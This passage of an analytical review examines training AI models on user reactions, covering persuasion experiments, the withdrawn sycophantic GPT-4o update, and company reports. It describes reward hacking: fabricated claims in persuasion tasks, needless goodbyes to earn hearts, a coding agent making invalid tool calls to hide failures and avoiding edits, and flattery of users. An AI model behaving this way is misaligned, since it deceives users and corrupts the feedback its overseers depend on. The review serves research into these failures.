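| Model and method | Sales: gain; misrepresentation | Elections: gain; disinformation | Social media: gain; disinformation |
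|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1; 0.91% → 1.43% | +2.4; 5.70% → 6.97% | +5.4; 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5; 0.91% → 1.27% | +3.0; 5.70% → 7.23% | +7.5; 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3; 2.28% → 2.41% | +4.2; 5.08% → 6.41% | +2.8; 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9; 2.28% → 2.60% | +4.9; 5.08% → 6.41% | +2.4; 7.78% → 5.53% |

The abstract reports these results as percentage rises, which makes them sound more dramatic. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but no real purchases were involved, and the two figures come from different training methods. The sales increase came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from Llama with text feedback and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran their GPT-4o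 detector three times, and the share of the untrained model's pitches it flagged ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than the rise.

The abstract's election figures are also mismatched. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language are Qwen's with rejection fine-tuning, which raised its vote share by only 2.4 points. The social-media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. Its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. This is the clearest harm in the study, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task while its win rate improved.

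The disinformation detector was also narrower than its name suggests, because it counted only numbers and statistics that were absent from the source. For example, it flagged a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere, and would miss a false claim with no number in it.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The gains were similar or larger. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Misrepresentation did not rise in proportion to sales. Qwen gained 7.75 points in sales with this audience while its misrepresentation rose by only 6% in relative terms,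 whereas with the original audience its misrepresentation had risen by 57% while sales barely rose.

They also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants each compared pitches for about half of 49 products and said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They chose the text-feedback model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result of 55.9%. This is encouraging evidence that a simulated audience can predict human taste in advertising copy, but it is less certain than the reported significance test implies, because that test treats all 925 choices as independent. About 19 people judged each pair, and most would choose the same pitch if it was plainly better. A correlation of roughly 0.15 between choices on the same pair would make the result compatible with chance. El and Zou also did not report whether people preferred the misleading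 pitches, so the experiment does not show that deception caused the preference.

### A juror who is hard to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues optimised much harder for an audience's reaction in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and stated a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was essentially the change in that probability.

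The most sceptical juror began at 10%. Before training, prosecutor models with 4 and 8 billion parameters raised this by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points out of a possible 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. With a juror who began at 50%, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor used false information less often. Training on trials also led the models to invent more when they later played an estate agent or a nutritionist.

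Instructions describing honest and dishonest tactics reduced the problem at first, as did fine-tuning on honest examples, but the effects faded as training went on. Models taught to recognise invented claims did so almost perfectly, but still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

Wei and colleagues got better results with a penalty, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic the prosecutor used. A tactic then increased the net reward only if it raised the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, models trained this way used about 55% fewer kinds of forbidden tactic, but their persuasiveness improved by only about 26%. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model reduced forbidden tactics further and improved persuasiveness more.

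Coercion fell more than dishonesty did, possibly because the penalty was the same for one invented claim as for ten, so the model had no reason to stop after the first. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the same model decided the penalties and did the final count. A prosecutor could have learned to avoid detection by that judge. Eshuijs and colleagues reduced this risk by using different judges for training and evaluation.

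### Persuading real people

The largest test with a human audience concerns politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

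Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect leaves the model itself unchanged, so it optimises less than reinforcement learning can. If predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Among open models with only basic chat training, the method increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A small Llama model became roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar to offer much choice.

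By contrast, fine-tuning a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues raised accuracy by 4.9 points and did not measurably increase persuasion. Whether training on audience reactions lowers accuracy therefore depends on how the developer uses them.

The persuasive gains seem to come mainly from the amount of information. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the reward model favoured replies with more such claims. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

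The false claims themselves may not have helped. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, its inaccuracy rose by 2.5 points but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that volume matters. AI systems with no special persuasion training beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers held an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching.

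In Wei and colleagues' trials, by contrast, false information was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. A simulated juror may be easier to fool than a person. The tasks also differ in how many true facts are available. A chatbot discussing immigration can always find another statistic, whereas a prosecutor with a short list of evidence must invent anything beyond it. If this explains the different results, a reward for persuasion will encourage dishonesty most when few true facts support the case.

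### From immediate approval to later adoption

All these rewards arrived within a conversation or straight after a message. Hindsight feedback would penalise the false booking confirmations, but it might not penalise the praise for users' political opinions.

The action advice task shows that a reward given after a short delay can still reinforce harmful advice. The simulated user could act on the chatbot's advice and then rate its later messages. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulation so that harmful actions led to a good experience, and they admit that this is unrealistic as a general rule. But a first cigarette or a successful theft may well please someone for a while. The reward would reflect the harm only if it came after the harm did, which for smoking could take decades.

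In the British political experiment, participants who talked to an ordinary version of GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion a month later. The researchers did not make the same check for chatbots guided by the reward model, so it is unknown whether the extra persuasion lasted or whether people later rejected the inaccurate claims. Training on the later opinion would also require more participants, because an effect that has shrunk to 40% of its original size takes about six times as many people to detect.

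Opinions may also be a poor stand-in for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to support and sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinion had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect on signing, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. In a second experiment comparing eight persuasion strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to obtain signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. A developer who wanted adoption but trained on stated opinion could therefore reinforce the wrong behaviour.

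Williams and colleagues tried rewarding behaviour over as many as ten steps, where theory predicts that manipulation should become more attractive. They found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable over the longer horizon, and they concluded that their method was too weak to exploit it, so the result is poor evidence that a chatbot trained on a month of return visits would be safe.

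## Reports from deployed chatbots, advertising and coding tools

Several companies have trained models on the behaviour of real users and published some of the results. In every case, the training reward either arrived within about an hour or came from old records. The companies used return visits and edit persistence mainly for later checks, so these reports provide more evidence about quick proxies than about delayed signals.

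| Product | Source of the training reward | When it arrived | Longest published check on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's chat characters | Whether users kept talking or asked for a different reply | Within the next message or two | Retention after 30 days |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Heart reactions | During the conversation | Heart reactions in a live trial |
| Meta's AI characters | Mostly annotators' choices, plus some user signals | Within 10 minutes, for continued chat | Engagement over 7 days |
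| Cursor's coding agent | Users' responses to its edits | Usually within an hour | Edit persistence, over an unstated period |
| Facebook's advert writer | Clicks on past adverts | Before training began | Clicks over 10 weeks |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Thumbs up or down, and choices between two replies | Straight after the reply | Usage in trials of unstated length |

### Conversation length and retention

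Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on records of what the app's users did. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot, which was not itself changed, drafted four replies at each turn, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward.

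One reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. A third predicted whether the user would both accept the reply and keep talking. To find out which model improved retention most, Irvine and colleagues gave a version of the chatbot using each one to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

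| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

A developer who chose between these versions by conversation length would have picked the one with the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. If those are standard errors, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which what prolongs a visit can differ from what brings people back.

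The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The abstract reports that an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%, but these two figures come from different tests.

Other tests at Chai showed how much these measures depend on things besides a reply's content. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two shortened them by 6%. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, whereas one that predicted ratings of at least two stars raised it by 8.7%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones.

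Irvine and colleagues reported no reward hacking, but choosing among only four drafts limits how much can occur. They regarded engagement as the purpose of such chatbots and did not measure whether users were better off.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta used reactions to train the model behind its assistant, Meta AI, where users can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as a reward partly because they correlate with later use. When a new user's first-day heart ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would be active between days 8 and 14 were 8% higher. If the probability would otherwise have been 30%, that corresponds to about 31.6%. For the same difference in first-day ratio, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down.

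This is weak evidence that hearts can stand in for retention. The analysis adjusted for first-day use of the assistant, but people who already like it may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. Hearts are also rare, at about one per thousand replies. If the ratio counts hearts per reply, the largest increase in Meta's trial would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay.

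Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users actually gave hearts. The model was therefore useful for comparing those versions, but Meta had not trained any of them directly on hearts, so the correlation does not establish that the model is useful for training new ones.

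They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live trial.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
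| 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models trained on annotators' judgments, so they are also proxies.

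The goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations unnecessarily, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

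But the extra goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, they would have raised the heart rate by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone may be a real improvement for some of those users, but hearts alone are not enough to establish that. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

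Han and colleagues limited the hacking by choosing a lower weight. They suggest a better fix would be to reward hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. They also considered other signals, including whether a user returns the next day, but warn that retention can be much harder to model because it comes late and may have little to do with any particular reply.

### A ceiling on the reward model's score

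Another team at Meta worked on AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the underlying model, the last eight of which Meta released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. The aim was to increase engagement, and each release went through a seven-day randomised trial with two main measures:

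$$\text{breadth} = \text{average share of periods in the week when a user was active}$$

$$\text{depth} = \text{average amount of use among users who were active at all}$$

Breadth is close to a very short-term measure of retention. Nie and colleagues do not disclose what kind of activity either measure counts.

The developers could not train on these weekly results directly, so the main reward came from a model trained on which of two replies annotators found more engaging. Predictions of whether a user would continue within ten minutes or leave a thumbs up had a smaller role, helping to select replies for the next version to imitate. Seven of the eight public versions increased both breadth and depth, by as much as 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Some of the increase came from new features rather than better conversation. Letting the characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%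 on its own.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but 43.7% of the time on conversations with internal testers. In the live trial, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had moved the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

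They responded by keeping the reward-model win rate below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and by watching for gaps between the two sets of conversations. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again. One failure in eight releases is thin evidence for that exact ceiling, though. The rule also limits the size of each step without limiting the total distance. If eight successive versions each beat the previous one 60% of the time, the standard model of such comparisons implies that the last would beat the starting version about 96% of the time:

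$$\frac{1.5^8}{1+1.5^8} \approx 0.96$$

The ceiling therefore works mainly by making the team check each modest change with real users before making another.

Unlike Han and colleagues, Nie and colleagues decided user signals were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users often skip the thumbs up when a character asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Users also give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common. Since some kinds of conversation get more approval than others, a reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply.

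The project also shows that a habit can persist even when it is no longer rewarded. Each new version practised on conversations that earlier versions had held with users. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the training prompts, which still contained the old habit.

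Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the choices in the September test set but only 57.5% of those from late December, losing about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. A model retrained on newer data matched 74.2% of the December choices. Such a rapid decline would be a serious problem for a developer trying to predict 60-day retention, because the newest complete records would already be two months old.

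The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. The lower score may matter little for a fictional companion but would matter more for a general assistant.

### Code edits

Programmers can often tell when a coding agent has failed, which should make their reactions harder to game. Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on those reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Before each release, the company runs automated tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse.

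In trials of Composer 1.5, edit persistence rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent also became 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the fall in complaints. Jackson and colleagues do not report sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to survive to count as persistent. The results suggest that training on quick reactions can slightly improve a slower measure, but the rise could come from code that lasts an extra day or an extra year.

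Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, which coding agents use to do things like read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent had made an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it.

Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of

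$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6,$$

while a broken call that removes the example from training has an effective reward of 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, and an honest attempt would be better.

In the other hack, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants its agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a flaw in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

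This is the opposite of the bias at Meta, where a reward based on thumbs ratings discouraged clarifying questions. In both cases, the reward for asking a question did not depend on how the work that followed turned out.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object when they can't, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

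The condition in that last claim is disputed. Broken tool calls and missing edits visibly hurt users, and a drop in editing shows up on a chart. But users may not complain about hidden faults such as security holes. Real users therefore protect best against hacks that interfere with what they are trying to do that day.

Cursor expects feedback to slow as agents take on longer tasks and users check in every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That would help with the clarifying-question problem, since a good question could earn credit through the finished work. But it would also be harder to work out which of the agent's actions deserved credit for the result.

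### Clicks on adverts

Facebook's advert-writing tool suggests variations on an advertiser's text, and the advertiser chooses which to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind it, AdLlama, on old records of which adverts people had clicked instead of on live reactions.

The records came from advertisers who had tested several texts while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Jiang and colleagues paired the texts and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). Dividing by views removes much of the effect of how often each text was shown, although Meta's delivery system still influences who sees each version. They then trained AdLlama to maximise the reward model's score, with the usual penalty for drifting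 from the original model and another for length, because the model tended to write adverts that were too long.

A ten-week trial in early 2024 gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected adverts. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so a gain is likely but its size is uncertain. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations with AdLlama without creating more adverts, which suggests that they liked its output. The extra variations may also have contributed to the higher click-through rate, because Meta's system favours the variations that perform best and had more to choose from.

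Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which they considered too rare and noisy to train on. They analysed clicks, views, and the numbers of adverts and variations, so their results cannot show whether people bought more or whether the text became less accurate. These measures would not necessarily reveal the extra deception that El and Zou found in some of their simulated sales pitches.

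AdLlama had two protections that the chatbots lacked. An advertiser had to approve each variation before anyone saw it, and Meta trained the model in a single round on past adverts, so the model's own outputs did not feed back into its training. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding such feedback in later versions so that the model can discover new styles. Any misleading style that attracts clicks could then reinforce itself.

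### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

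OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company has not published the reward weights.

A simple example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose that a flattering reply scores 0.5 points more than an honest one on predicted thumbs but 1 point less on the main reward. If thumbs have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply wins when

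$$0.5w > 1-w, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Training still favours honesty below that weight, but the preferred reply changes abruptly above it, even though neither signal has changed. Tests at a lower weight, or of each change on its own, could miss the problem. OpenAI reports that the individual changes had looked beneficial.

Before release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Automated tests looked good, though, and the small number of users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' response. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

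Return visits might avoid the problems of short-term feedback, and OpenAI moved toward them in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is "useful enough to come back to".

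Press reports make that inference look doubtful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation of the episode, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to a summary in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. If this is right, return visits counted in favour of the flattering model, and using them in place of thumbs ratings would not have prevented its release, at least over the period the tests covered.

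The flattery may also have begun well before the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o since its early versions. The Wall Street Journal story, reposted by Low (2025) under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, relied largely on unnamed people who had worked on the model. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

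Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people loved them on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. OpenAI's dashboards tracked how many daily users the model added, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. In this account, OpenAI trained the model on users' immediate choices and judged its success by daily use. The two signals agreed, although some staff had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe.

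Users' attachment to a model complicates the evidence. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Under a reward based on retention, that reaction would have counted in favour of the older behaviour. But return visits cannot show whether those users were better off with GPT-4o without some measure of their welfare.

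OpenAI continued to draw on user signals. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The company told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. It also said it had changed its training so that feedback would not have too much influence on later models.

The episode only partly supports Cursor's view that real users expose cheating. Feedback from the full user base helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days, but the users in its earlier trials had not revealed it.

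### What company reports can establish

Company trials are good evidence of cause and effect within a product because they randomly assign very large numbers of users or advertisers. An increase in hearts or clicks therefore probably comes from the new model. Companies' reports of failures are also fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Together, the trials and reports leave little doubt that models in commercial use learn to exploit rewards based on users' reactions.

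These reports give much less information about how often such hacks happen. Companies can report only the hacks they notice, and they choose which of those to publish. Cursor found its clarifying-question problem because editing fell sharply, and Meta could count goodbyes because the word is easy to search for. A gradual rise in confident but unsupported advice would be harder to spot. Outsiders also lack many of the figures needed to check the results. For instance, Chai published only relative changes in retention, so its 30% increase could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%.

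The best test of a delayed reward would be to train one copy of a model on immediate reactions and another on retention or long-term edit persistence, then judge both by something that neither reward measured. That could be the number of security faults found a year later for a coding agent, or the accuracy of advice or the welfare of users for a chatbot. None of these companies' reports includes such a comparison.

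## Experiments on people: do return visits track users' interests?

Company trials can show that a change brought people back, but not that coming back was good for them. Other experiments, which also ask people what they want or measure how they fare, suggest that return visits are a better guide to people's interests than clicks, but still a poor one. People leave products that keep disappointing them, but they also return out of habit, because their friends are there, or perhaps because a chatbot tells them they are right.

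### From clicks to return visits

Developers of recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, have long tried to reward something slower than a click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) covers many of these attempts, drawing on a one-day workshop with 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute, as well as company statements and leaked documents. Many of the underlying experiments are large and randomised, but outsiders can rarely check them.

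In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. The company reported that clicks fell at first but that retention rose in the long run. Later it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5%, and a developer who ended the test then would have rejected the change. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

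Facebook found a similar pattern when it switched off quality signals in an experiment. Activity was up slightly after a month, with about 0.4% more posts seen, but down after two years. The signals against clickbait and ad farms (websites that exist mainly to show adverts) mattered most.

These cases are the best evidence for delayed signals, because the quick measure pointed in the wrong direction both times. They also show how long the delay may have to be. YouTube's result took up to three months to reverse, and Facebook's took between one month and two years, so a reward for 30-day retention could have missed the reversal. Both companies' long-run measures also tracked how much people used the product rather than how well it served them.

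Engagement and retention generally move together, though clickbait is a partial exception. Several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed. Those users spend less time on the platform and return less often, and the difference lasts for months or years. In experiments in 2020, such a feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back, and adding quality signals often brings back more of them.

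Platforms have had more trouble telling whether those users are better off. Most ranking changes have no measurable effect on satisfaction with the platform. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the standard calculation, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes survey responses from about 6,400 people in each group. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, such results don't show that platforms have no effect on well-being. An experiment on individual users cannot detect, for instance, how a ranking changes what publishers produce.

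### Pinterest's stand-ins for return visits

Most platforms that want to retain users still train on signals that arrive sooner than retention data. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing service Pinterest chose its signals. They studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded a lasting change, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users made that change. A statistical model trained on the day's behaviour scored 0.65 to 0.70 at distinguishing them from the rest, where 0.5 is chance.

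People who clicked on many images were more likely to become regular users, but they had also seen more images, so the raw counts could be misleading. The team therefore divided each user's actions by the number of images seen and compared the result with the user's own recent habits. After this correction, saving images and exploring related ones in depth still predicted more future use, while frequent clicking and shallow browsing across many topics predicted less.

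Pinterest then rewarded a recommendation for what the user did later in the same session:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the value of the user's $i$-th action after the recommendation, and $\gamma$ gives later actions less credit. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values. If a save is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and the user's first and fifth actions are saves, the recommendation's reward from those saves is 1 + 0.41 = 1.41. In trials lasting three to four weeks, this kind of reward raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%.

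Pinterest also tried a reward that penalised recommendations people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results on the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and that their retention was getting worse. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the app. Pinterest then lowered the threshold to half a second for less active users, and in a month-long trial the trends were positive for both them and more active users. The longer measurement was a useful check on the quick signal, but only because the team looked at less active users separately.

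The case for these stand-ins depends on a chain of correlations. Deeper actions go with longer sessions, and people return sooner after longer sessions. When Pinterest compared sessions longer and shorter than five minutes, users returned a median of about two hours sooner after the longer ones. But someone who wants to redecorate a kitchen may browse for longer and come back sooner without either causing the other. Long sessions are also an ambiguous sign in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because moreish content prolongs visits that people regret. Pinterest found that users hid and reported fewer items after the corrected penalty, which is mildly encouraging, but it did not measure their welfare.

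Some large platforms still aim mainly to increase time spent. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou, whose apps have 400 million daily users. Its main result is that time spent rose by 0.47% in one app and 0.74% in another. The developers worried that the recommender would exploit errors in a learned reward model, so they added feedback from real users and adjusted watch time for video length. These changes make the reward a more accurate measure of what holds people's attention, but they don't show whether holding it is good for anyone.

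### What people say they want

One way to learn users' interests is to ask them, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues did on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 American users, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

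Twitter's internal trials had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, but participants in the audit preferred the ranked tweets overall by only 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The people who wrote the ranked tweets sounded angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. The ranked tweets also contained more hostility towards political opponents, and participants felt worse about the other side after reading them.

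Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test rankings for their effect on retention. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. If Twitter did choose its ranking partly by whether users returned, that did not prevent the ranked tweets from making readers angrier.

Ranking by stated preference also had side effects. The researchers re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents greatly reduced that hostility without showing people more of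 their own side.

The audit covered a single point in time and did not track whether people came back. Each new list drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Still, if engagement simply measures preference, it is hard to explain why what held people's attention differed from what they asked for.

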